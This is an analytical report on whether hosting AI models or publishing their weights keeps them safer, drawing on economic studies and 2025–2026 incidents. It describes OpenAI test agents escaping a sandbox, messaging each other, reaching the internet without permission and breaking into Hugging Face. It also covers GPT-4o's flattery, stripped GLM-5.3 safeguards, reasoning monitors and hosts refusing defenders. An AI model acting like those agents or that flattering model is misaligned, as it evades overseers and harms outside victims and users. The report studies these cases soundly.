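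Lessees have little financial reason to treat a taxi gently. Jackson and Schneider (2010) explain in *Do Social Connections Reduce Moral Hazard?* that a lessee pays a flat fee, buys the fuel and keeps all the fares. The owner spends $4,000 to $10,000 a year on maintenance and repairs and $7,000 to $13,000 a year on insurance, and pays about $28,000 to replace the vehicle. During the study period, the city capped a long-term lessee's deposit at $500. If a lessee cuts across traffic to reach a passenger, the owner therefore pays most of the bill for worn brakes or a crash, while the lessee keeps the fare.

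FinanceProfessorBlog's *SSRN-Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts* (2009) quotes the main figures from a 2008 draft of Schneider's paper. They describe lessees' records in 2005.

| Outcome | Lessees' rate compared with owner-drivers' | Share of lessees' total due to moral hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per mile | 62% higher | 18% |
| Driving violations per mile | 64% higher | 34% |
| Failed vehicle inspections | 67% higher | 30% |

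The last column gives the share of all the lessees' accidents, violations or failures that moral hazard explains, not its share of the gap between lessees and owner-drivers. If owner-drivers had 100 accidents over some distance, lessees would have 162 over the same distance. Moral hazard would explain 18% of the 162, or about 29, which is just under half of the extra 62. Similarly, it would explain about 56 of the extra 64 violations and 50 of the extra 67 inspection failures. These figures are rough because Schneider's estimates also account for how much drivers used their taxis.

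The rest of the gap reflects other differences between the two groups, since careful or experienced drivers may be more likely to buy a taxi. To correct for this, Schneider first compared lessees with owners who had similar recorded characteristics.

That can't account for traits nobody recorded, so Schneider also used an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a driver leases but doesn't otherwise affect the driver's record. The instrument was how common taxi ownership was in the driver's community. If drivers from communities where ownership is common have fewer accidents, and nothing else about those communities makes them drive better, then ownership is probably the reason. The second condition is the weak point, because some communities might encourage both owning a taxi and driving carefully.

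Schneider also followed 1,130 drivers who switched from leasing to owning, and compared each one's record before and after. This controls for lasting differences between drivers, but a driver might buy a taxi just as they were becoming more cautious anyway. According to the draft, all these approaches gave qualitatively similar results. Since each could mislead for a different reason, their agreement makes it fairly likely that leasing itself leads to less careful driving.

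A taxi owner who drives gently to save on repairs also makes the street safer for other people, because a crash that damages the taxi may injure a pedestrian. Owning a copy of a model's weights doesn't protect strangers in this way, because using the model for fraud doesn't damage the copy.

### Leasing from someone you know

Most of New York's taxi owners and drivers were immigrants. Jackson and Schneider tested whether drivers who leased their taxis took more care when the owner came from the same country as they did. In their sample, 44% of these drivers leased from an owner from their own country.

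Jackson and Schneider compared drivers' records before and after they switched to or from an owner born in the same country. They also used the distance from a driver's home to the nearest owner from that country as an instrument, since living nearby makes a driver more likely to lease from such an owner. Finally, they grouped drivers by country of birth and compared groups with high and low rates of this kind of leasing. All three methods showed better driving records among people who leased from a compatriot. In the published version of 2011, they estimated the improvement at almost half a standard deviation, which measures how widely drivers' records vary.

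Most of this evidence concerns summonses for breaking taxi rules, because accidents were too rare to be as informative. In six months, about 24% of drivers received a summons and 4% had a serious accident. The effect was largest for summonses that cost the owner money. It was also stronger when many people from the same country lived near the owner, but not when they lived near the driver. Jackson and Schneider took this as a sign that drivers feared losing standing in the owner's community.

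A host has few ties of this kind with someone who signs up online using a bank card. It has more with a vetted hospital or security company, which would struggle to return under another name after a ban.

Contracts can sometimes encourage careful use, as social ties do. Weisburd, Bird and Benporath argue in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in the Leasing Market* that an option to buy a leased car at a low price can encourage care that no contract could specify, presumably because the driver may end up owning the car. Hosts don't offer customers the model at the end of a subscription. Even if they did, customers would have no such reason to take care, because use doesn't wear out the weights.

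### Good maintenance and careless use

In *Does the Master's Eye Fatten the Cattle?*, Menichini and Romano (2018) model the owner's and the user's incentives together. A company that is short of money borrows to buy a machine. The lender will take the machine if business goes badly, so the company may decide maintaining it isn't worth the cost.

If the company leases the machine instead of buying it, the leasing firm maintains it. The leasing firm has reason to do this well, because it will own the machine whatever happens to the company's business. But the company no longer pays for maintenance, so it has no reason to handle the machine gently. The leasing firm expects this and charges a higher fee.

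In the model, companies short of money do better to lease when careful handling has little effect on upkeep costs, and to buy when it has a large effect. The hospitals whose scanners failed more often under full-protection plans weren't leasing, but they probably had the same weak incentive as lessees to handle equipment carefully.

The first half of this argument applies well to AI. A host can maintain a model for thousands of customers who lack the money or skill to do it themselves. The second half needs some changes, because rough use doesn't wear out a model. Careless use of AI means things like acting on an answer without checking it, or leaving an account's password where a thief can find it. Customers suffer much of the harm from these mistakes, so they have some reason to be careful even though they don't own the model.

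Menichini and Romano's leasing firm wants its customers to take care because it pays for the repairs. A host doesn't have this reason to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who uses a hosted model to harass an ex-partner doesn't damage the model.

### What a host can learn from watching

Taxi owners would care a great deal about how their lessees drive, but Jackson and Schneider say nobody could monitor driving style at reasonable cost. An owner who drives the day shift and leases out the night shift can't easily tell whose driving wore out the brakes. An AI host can store every request, link it to an account and search the records within minutes, which might seem to solve the taxi owner's problem.

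A host's logs work well for detecting misuse that is recognisable from the text or the volume, such as an account that asks for 10,000 versions of the same begging email. They work badly when the same words could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, either a security consultant or a thief could ask when a museum's guards change shifts. A thief could also spread the questions over several accounts or hosts so that no one set looks suspicious. Many people also use hosted models through another company's app, so the host may not know who they are.

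Having people review flagged requests also costs money. In an invented example, a host receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its filter flags 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That comes to 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 1% of the flags are correct. If reviewers paid $40 an hour spend five minutes on each flag, the work costs about $34,000, or $340 for every harmful request caught.

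If each harmful request would have cost outsiders $10,000, the reviews save society far more than they cost. But the host gains from them only if it expects to pay for at least 3.4% of that harm. A host can monitor use much more cheaply than a taxi owner can because it sees every request, but it has less reason to do so.

### Software that customers run and software they rent

For decades, software companies have had to choose between selling copies of a program and hosting it. Under a perpetual licence, a customer pays once to use the program indefinitely and may pay again for an upgrade. With software as a service, the customer pays a subscription and the publisher normally runs the program.

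Choudhary (2007), in *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, modelled how the two arrangements, which differ in how new features reach customers, affect a publisher's spending on product development. Choudhary found that in most conditions a publisher invests more under the subscription model and so produces better software. The publisher also earns more under those conditions, and society as a whole is better off.

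An invented example shows how the timing of improvements could matter. A publisher can spend $15 million on a feature that will be worth $1 million a month to its customers for the next two years. If it hosts the software, it can switch the feature on as soon as it is ready and charge up to $24 million. If it sells licences and the next version isn't due for a year, it can charge for only the second year, at most $12 million. So the publisher develops the feature only if it hosts.

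This supports the argument that hosts have good reason to improve what their customers value, though that may not include protecting outsiders. Timing also matters less for security fixes, because publishers often send them to licence holders without waiting for the next version.

Microsoft sells some programs both as hosted services and as software that customers run themselves, and both kinds have had serious failures. In July 2025, attackers broke into organisations through SharePoint, a Microsoft program for storing and sharing documents. They exploited flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft said the flaws didn't affect the version it hosts.

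Microsoft had issued patches for closely related flaws earlier that month, but attackers found a way around them. Microsoft then issued emergency patches, which customers had to install on each server. Customers also had to replace certain secret keys, because an attacker who had copied them could get back in after the server was patched. The Dutch security company Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems.

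Microsoft made both versions, so the difference can't be due to one developer being generally more careful than another, but it could be due to differences in the code. The attacks illustrate how slow repairs can be when thousands of customers have to make them, but they don't show that subscription revenue had made Microsoft more careful with the hosted version.

Two years earlier, Microsoft's own hosting was the weak point. Intruders whom US officials linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials for mailboxes in the company's hosted email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in 2024 that the intruders had accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Customers could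 not fix the fault themselves, but once Microsoft knew about it, the company could block the key for everyone.

Hosting can reduce the average damage while making the worst case much worse. In another invented example, 1,000 organisations each run their own server with a 5% chance of a break-in during a year, so about 50 will suffer one. If a single host serves all 1,000 and has a 1% chance of a failure that exposes every customer, the average is 10 a year, but a failure hits all 1,000 at once. The host is safer on average as long as its chance of such a failure is below 5%.

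The worst case for an AI host could include theft of the weights. Microsoft could stop accepting the stolen key, but an AI developer can't similarly disable a stolen copy of its model.

The board concluded that the email intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. Customers notice an outage within minutes but can't see how old a signing key is, so a host that worries about losing them may put more effort into keeping its service running than into dangers hidden from them.

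The State Department was able to notice the intrusion in June 2023 because it had paid for a more expensive Microsoft plan that included detailed records of mailbox access. Microsoft did not then supply these records to customers on cheaper plans. It later made more of them available at no extra charge, after US officials pressed it.

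## Do hosted providers keep their models safe after launch?

AI hosts' records reveal more than Microsoft's mailbox logs do, because people type their plans and worries into chatbots. Outsiders can't read these records, so most of what the public knows about how hosts use them comes from the hosts. Still, the hosts' reports and several public failures in 2025 and 2026 provide enough evidence to judge some of what the hosts did.

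### Banning accounts

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since 2024. It can use its logs to learn about a user's other activities as well as to spot forbidden requests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI learned from those reports of what it called a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

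OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. The operators also had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, which revealed some of their security precautions.

In August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that the institute used the names of real researchers.

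OpenAI announced bans on two more campaigns in October, according to the security news site The Record. Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

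These bans cost OpenAI little revenue, since an influence campaign may need only a handful of accounts. Paying the investigators presumably costs more. The company gets favourable news coverage and some goodwill from governments. People misled by a fake document have no leverage over OpenAI as customers, so the bans are evidence that a host will do some work to protect outsiders, at least when the work is cheap and makes the host look good.

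It's much harder to tell how well OpenAI does this work. Its reports cover the campaigns it caught and decided to publicise, and nobody knows how many it missed.

A ban also affects only one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the people behind these campaigns may use different AI models at different stages of their work. In October 2025, the company reported that a probably Russian operation had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

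Some attackers reach hosted models through a middleman. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to the news site CyberScoop, the centre said attackers were using either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

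A host that bans a reseller may still not know who the reseller's customers were, and those customers can buy access from someone else. As with spammers, the host's financial interest in stopping a reseller depends on how the reseller pays. A reseller that uses stolen cards or shares a flat-fee subscription costs the host money, while one that pays by the token earns it money, at least until someone traces an attack to that reseller. Hosts therefore have a stronger financial reason to look for fraud against themselves than for attacks on other people.

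### Changing a model that people already use

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it much more flattering. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation of what had gone wrong.

User ratings were part of the explanation. Training rewards a model for answers that score well, and for this update OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thought the added score had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

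Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions. It later said it would treat this kind of model behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

The quick withdrawal shows an advantage of hosting. If OpenAI had published those weights, people who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using them. But the host's close connection to its customers also helped cause the problem. Many customers liked the flattery, whereas the usual argument for hosting assumes that they complain or leave when a model fails them. A person who has decided to stop taking their medication, for example, might well give a higher rating to a model that congratulates them.

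OpenAI ran into another problem with the same model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some had come to think of it as a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is probably hundreds of thousands of people. The company explained the decision mainly by the move to newer models, so the removal is weak evidence that a host will give up a popular model for safety reasons. The earlier reversal is better evidence that paying customers can delay a retirement. A delay isn't always bad, since losing a familiar model without warning distressed some people, but the same pressure might also lead a host to keep a model with outdated safeguards.

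Between the protest and the final removal, OpenAI improved a safeguard in a model that people were already using. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company consulted more than 170 clinicians, updated its default model, and said that unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations fell by 65% to 80%.

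OpenAI decided what counted as unsatisfactory and measured the improvement itself. Still, an open-weight developer could hardly have done the same, because it couldn't have estimated how many people were in danger. OpenAI may have acted more from fear of the courts than from fear of losing subscribers, since a teenager's parents had sued it two months earlier.

Customers are much less likely to notice a missing safeguard than the changes they quickly noticed with GPT-4o, when it became too flattering and when it disappeared. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic belatedly discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen a model's use. The company then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

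A customer asking for help with a spreadsheet gets the same answer whether or not that filter is working. Hosting let Anthropic fix the gap for everyone, but for eleven months neither lost revenue nor complaints alerted it to the problem.

### Keeping a new model for defenders

Anthropic gave up possible revenue when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders under its Project Glasswing programme. It gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, and dozens of other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

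This is probably the clearest case on record of a host restricting a product to protect outsiders. Anthropic could have sold the model widely at a high price. But it may have given up less than it appears, because it gained publicity and closer relations with some of the world's largest software buyers, and serving such a demanding model to everyone would have taken a great deal of computing power.

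Only a host could have run the programme in this form. If Anthropic had sent the weights to dozens of organisations, a single leak would have ended the head start.

But Anthropic chose the partners, and most people who defend computer systems were not among them. Commey measures this limitation with a number for defensive reach, which reflects both how many defenders a policy helps and how varied they are. To illustrate, Commey assumes a reach of 1 for a full release of weights, 0.48 for early access by selected defenders and 0.18 for ordinary controlled access. The reasoning is sensible, since another hundred engineers at Microsoft won't find the flaws in a small hospital's unusual software. Commey argues that a chosen group can substitute for broad access only if its coverage and speed are similar to those of everyone exposed to attack.

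### The Hugging Face break-in

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face used AI to sort the records and reconstruct the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days.

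Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable refused much of this work, and Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 replaced them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines also kept the attack records, and the passwords in them, within the company.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. That is reasonable advice for a company whose business is running AI systems, but a town council would struggle to follow it.

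Anthropic lost very little by refusing. It missed some fees and received some bad publicity, and the publicity probably came only because Hugging Face is well known. But if a host helps an attacker, its name may appear in every report of the damage.

As a made-up example, suppose a host receives 1,000 requests to analyse records of an attack, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. Each time the host refuses a defender, the delay costs the defender $5,000, but the host loses only $20. Each time the host helps an attacker, victims lose $100,000 and the host loses $10,000 through bad publicity.

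| Host's policy | Cost to the host | Cost to defenders and victims |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all 1,000 | $19,800 | $4.95 million |
| Answer all 1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

Refusing everyone makes the host about $80,000 better off and everyone else nearly $4 million worse off. Making the host pay for all the harm attackers do would only strengthen its reason to refuse, unless it also had to pay for the harm its refusals cause.

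Now suppose the host could check each customer's identity for $100 and refuse only the attackers. That would save the defenders their $4.95 million. But the checks would cost the host $100,000, so it would still do better to refuse everyone. A host might pay for the checks if defenders were valuable customers or if a government required it. TechCentral.ie reports that after the attack, OpenAI invited Hugging Face to join its private programme for evaluating models. That may help Hugging Face next time, but it doesn't help other defenders.

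The break-in also harmed an outsider before OpenAI had delivered the main model involved to anyone. An open-weight developer also trains and tests its models on its own systems, so the same thing could have happened there. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether hosting or releasing weights is safer, but it does show that a developer's care before delivery matters either way.

OpenAI's customers had better protection than Hugging Face did. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's safeguards could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during this kind of test. It hadn't applied them to the models it was testing, because it was trying to find out what those models could do and which safeguards they would need.

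OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, after an alert about its internal systems.

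The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or interrupt its products, so an ordinary subscriber had no direct reason to leave. The company still paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It said the cost and delay to its research were significant.

A host can make expensive changes after a failure that its customers barely noticed. But OpenAI had other reasons to act, because the agents had also broken into its own research systems and it faced pressure from researchers and the public. It might have done less if the victim had been obscure and the agents had stayed out of its network.

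OpenAI may have been slower to disclose an incident that attracted less attention, in which its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the company seems to have known many months before the public did.

### Who can check the hosts

Customers can't see most of a host's safety work, and outside researchers have limited access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and what kind of access they get, and that researchers who probe a model can lose their access or face legal threats.

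According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have not been able to examine developers' live internal systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on what such assessments should cover, how evaluators should disclose the results or what should happen next.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closest to publicly checking a host. In October 2026, it reviewed part of the risk report Anthropic had issued in August. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was correct (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

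But they agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk could rise as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they are now.

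Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that the company had left out of the public version of its report.

METR based its review entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed passages or stopped publication, so it controlled whether the public would read the criticism. To its credit, Anthropic did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft.

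A host that looks after its customers may still leave some risks from its models unaddressed. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through use inside the company. If so, the most important safeguard against this risk is Anthropic's monitoring of the AI systems its own staff use, and customers neither see nor pay for that monitoring.

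Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists uncomfortable facts that Anthropic disclosed, including an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A company that publishes such facts gives critics material that a more secretive rival doesn't. Unless all hosts have a duty to disclose, each has a reason to keep quiet about its worst mistakes.

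Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it couldn't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help criminals or competitors, but that trusted evaluators could study this information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

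The first results show how much this right can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had much better access than for its review of the risk report, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

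METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers still have to trust it for much of the reasoning. In October, METR had seen less but Anthropic had redacted nothing, so giving the evaluators more access didn't give the public better evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The October review is a reason to doubt that these ties prevent METR from criticising Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR needs Anthropic's permission for access and can't order the company to change anything.

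Evaluators with more authority would still need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't make standardised safety claims that others could clearly verify or disprove. Models do well on tests of good behaviour, but it's hard to tell whether training has made them safer or only taught them to pass the tests.

Publishing weights would solve only part of this problem, because researchers still couldn't see how a developer monitors its internal agents or what happened in a test two months before release. To check those things, someone needs access inside the company.

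Several companies have allowed some outside assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A 2026 Illinois law goes further and requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, and a company could comply fully and still miss a danger that its own safety plan didn't anticipate.

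## Does irreversible release make developers more careful beforehand?

Developers cannot withdraw weights once they are published. If this makes them look harder for dangers beforehand, the effect should be visible in releases they postponed. OpenAI and Z.AI have each postponed a release of weights and given safety as the reason.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The two gpt-oss models were the first language models whose weights OpenAI had released since GPT-2 in 2019. On July 11, 2025, a few days before the planned launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the models on August 5, about three weeks late.

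Because users can retrain open weights, OpenAI's researchers tested what a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power could do with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model to stop refusing and to become as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and at hacking. They compared the result with other developers' open models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields.

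Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. It may have been slightly better than existing open models at biology, but the researchers didn't think it substantially advanced what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI designed extra tests for gpt-oss because users would be able to retrain it. This is probably the best evidence that irreversibility can make a developer more careful. OpenAI was already selling access to o3, which was more capable, so a company that looked only at a model's abilities would have worried less about gpt-oss. Both models came from the same company, so differences in country or wealth can't explain the extra tests. But OpenAI was releasing language-model weights for the first time in six years, with many people watching, and may have taken more care than it would for a routine release.

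The "worst case" was also only the worst that OpenAI's researchers could produce in the summer of 2025. People can keep finding better ways to retrain the same weights for as long as copies exist. After the release, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the smaller model. The findings could improve OpenAI's next model, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

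### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so Wagner may be sympathetic to the company.

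If Wagner is right, Chinese developers had been publishing weights for years without such a delay, though those releases were just as irreversible. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 in June. The difference in August was that the company could see a particular danger. Its model card for the new weights, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" and that the model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of turning flaws into attacks.

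Z.AI had some control over that ability, however. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. It could have done less of that training, so that users never had the extra ability to misuse.

The delay may also have had a commercial benefit. Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, and saying that a model is too good at hacking to publish immediately advertises it. Z.AI may also have been sincere in arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and it promised to audit selected open-source projects.

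The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and set no end date. One would expect the opposite if irreversibility were the main reason for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic could have opened access and closed it again if things went badly, but they kept the restrictions, while Z.AI, which couldn't reverse its decision, waited two weeks.

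Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and a "trusted access" programme that reserves the most sensitive functions for verified users. These protections apply only to Z.AI's own service. Of the protections they list, only the model's training to reject malicious tasks is also built into the released weights.

It's hard to tell what the security assessment achieved. The model card gives results on 16 benchmarks, including three for cyber ability, but none measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. Z.AI also doesn't explain in the card what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

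Testing prevents harm only if a bad result would change what the developer does. Suppose testing has a 30% chance of revealing a danger that would cost outsiders $100 million. If the developer would then fix the problem or cancel the release, testing prevents $30 million of harm on average. If the developer has already promised customers the weights and would publish them anyway, even thorough testing prevents none of that harm.

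### What outsiders found after the release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. According to Blanco's summary in *GLM-5.3* (2026), CAISI found that the model was the most capable open-weight model yet in cybersecurity, and about four months behind the leading American models.

Anthropic followed with its own test results on September 29. On known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April, did so in 56 (14%). The difference could be chance. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none.

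GLM-5.3 looks further behind in Z.AI's own figures, partly because they compare it with the newer Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time. Blanco, citing the news site The Decoder, cautions that the simulation didn't run any code, so it measured whether the model would help with an attack, not whether the attack would have worked.

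The cost of removing the safeguards matters as much as the failure rate. Anthropic's team spent about $4,400 on computing to produce a copy that refused only about 3% of harmful requests on one standard test, down from more than 90%. According to Anthropic, several other developers had published altered copies of this kind within days of the release. Others can download such a copy without repeating the work.

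Anthropic has a commercial interest in such warnings, but sources without that interest support parts of its account. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, warned in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. In late October, the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which could also hurt the customers running it.

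All these assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared after Z.AI had published the weights, so their findings could improve only later models. Outsiders can test models earlier, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released it.

### Lambert's reply

When Lambert replied to such warnings on October 6, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert added that most known AI-assisted attacks have been publicly linked to closed models. Lambert also admitted having a lot to learn about cybersecurity and expected the true answer to take years to emerge.

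The record of known attacks is biased because much of it comes from hosts' logs, and nobody keeps comparable logs for private copies of GLM-5.3. Closed models would therefore appear in more of the known attacks even if criminals used open and closed models equally.

After a wave of software flaws was disclosed later that month, Lambert conceded that "fine" might have been the wrong word for what was coming, and that some AI safety researchers deserved more credit for predicting a period of instability. But the flaws had been disclosed, not necessarily exploited, and defenders using the same models may have found many of them.

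British officials reported a rise in attacks with AI agents. The rise began soon after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, but the timing is only weak evidence that the release caused it, because the attackers were also buying resold access to hosted models.

If Lambert turns out to be right about the damage, that would be good news about GLM-5.3 but little evidence of how careful Z.AI was. The company had to decide in August, before anyone knew how many criminals would use the model or how quickly defenders would fix their software.

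### How long developers wait

Commey compares how long five models' developers took to publish the weights after announcing the model.

| Model | Developer | Days from announcement to weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | OpenAI | 264 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 0 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 11 |

On the same measure, GLM-5.3 took about 14 days. Commey chose the five cases to illustrate different kinds of release and warns that they can't show how common each kind is.

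The gaps are also a poor measure of care. The gap for gpt-oss is zero because OpenAI's tests and three-week delay came before the formal announcement. Meta had also done some testing before it announced Llama 3.1. Its paper on the Llama 3 models describes an experiment in which 62 staff volunteers attempted simulated hacking with and without the model, and Meta found no significant benefit from using it. DeepSeek's gap is also zero, but the company published a detailed safety evaluation of R1 only in September 2025, eight months after the release, in a version of its paper for the journal *Nature*.

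A developer can have commercial reasons for leaving a long gap between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3 from the day it announced the model, so for 11 days customers couldn't get it from a competitor running the same weights.

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a developer delaying release because it was worried about misuse. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so in 2019 it released four versions of increasing size over about nine months and looked for signs of abuse between releases. GPT-2 had the longest wait in the table, although it was the least dangerous model. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, nearly 2,000 times as many, and is far more capable.

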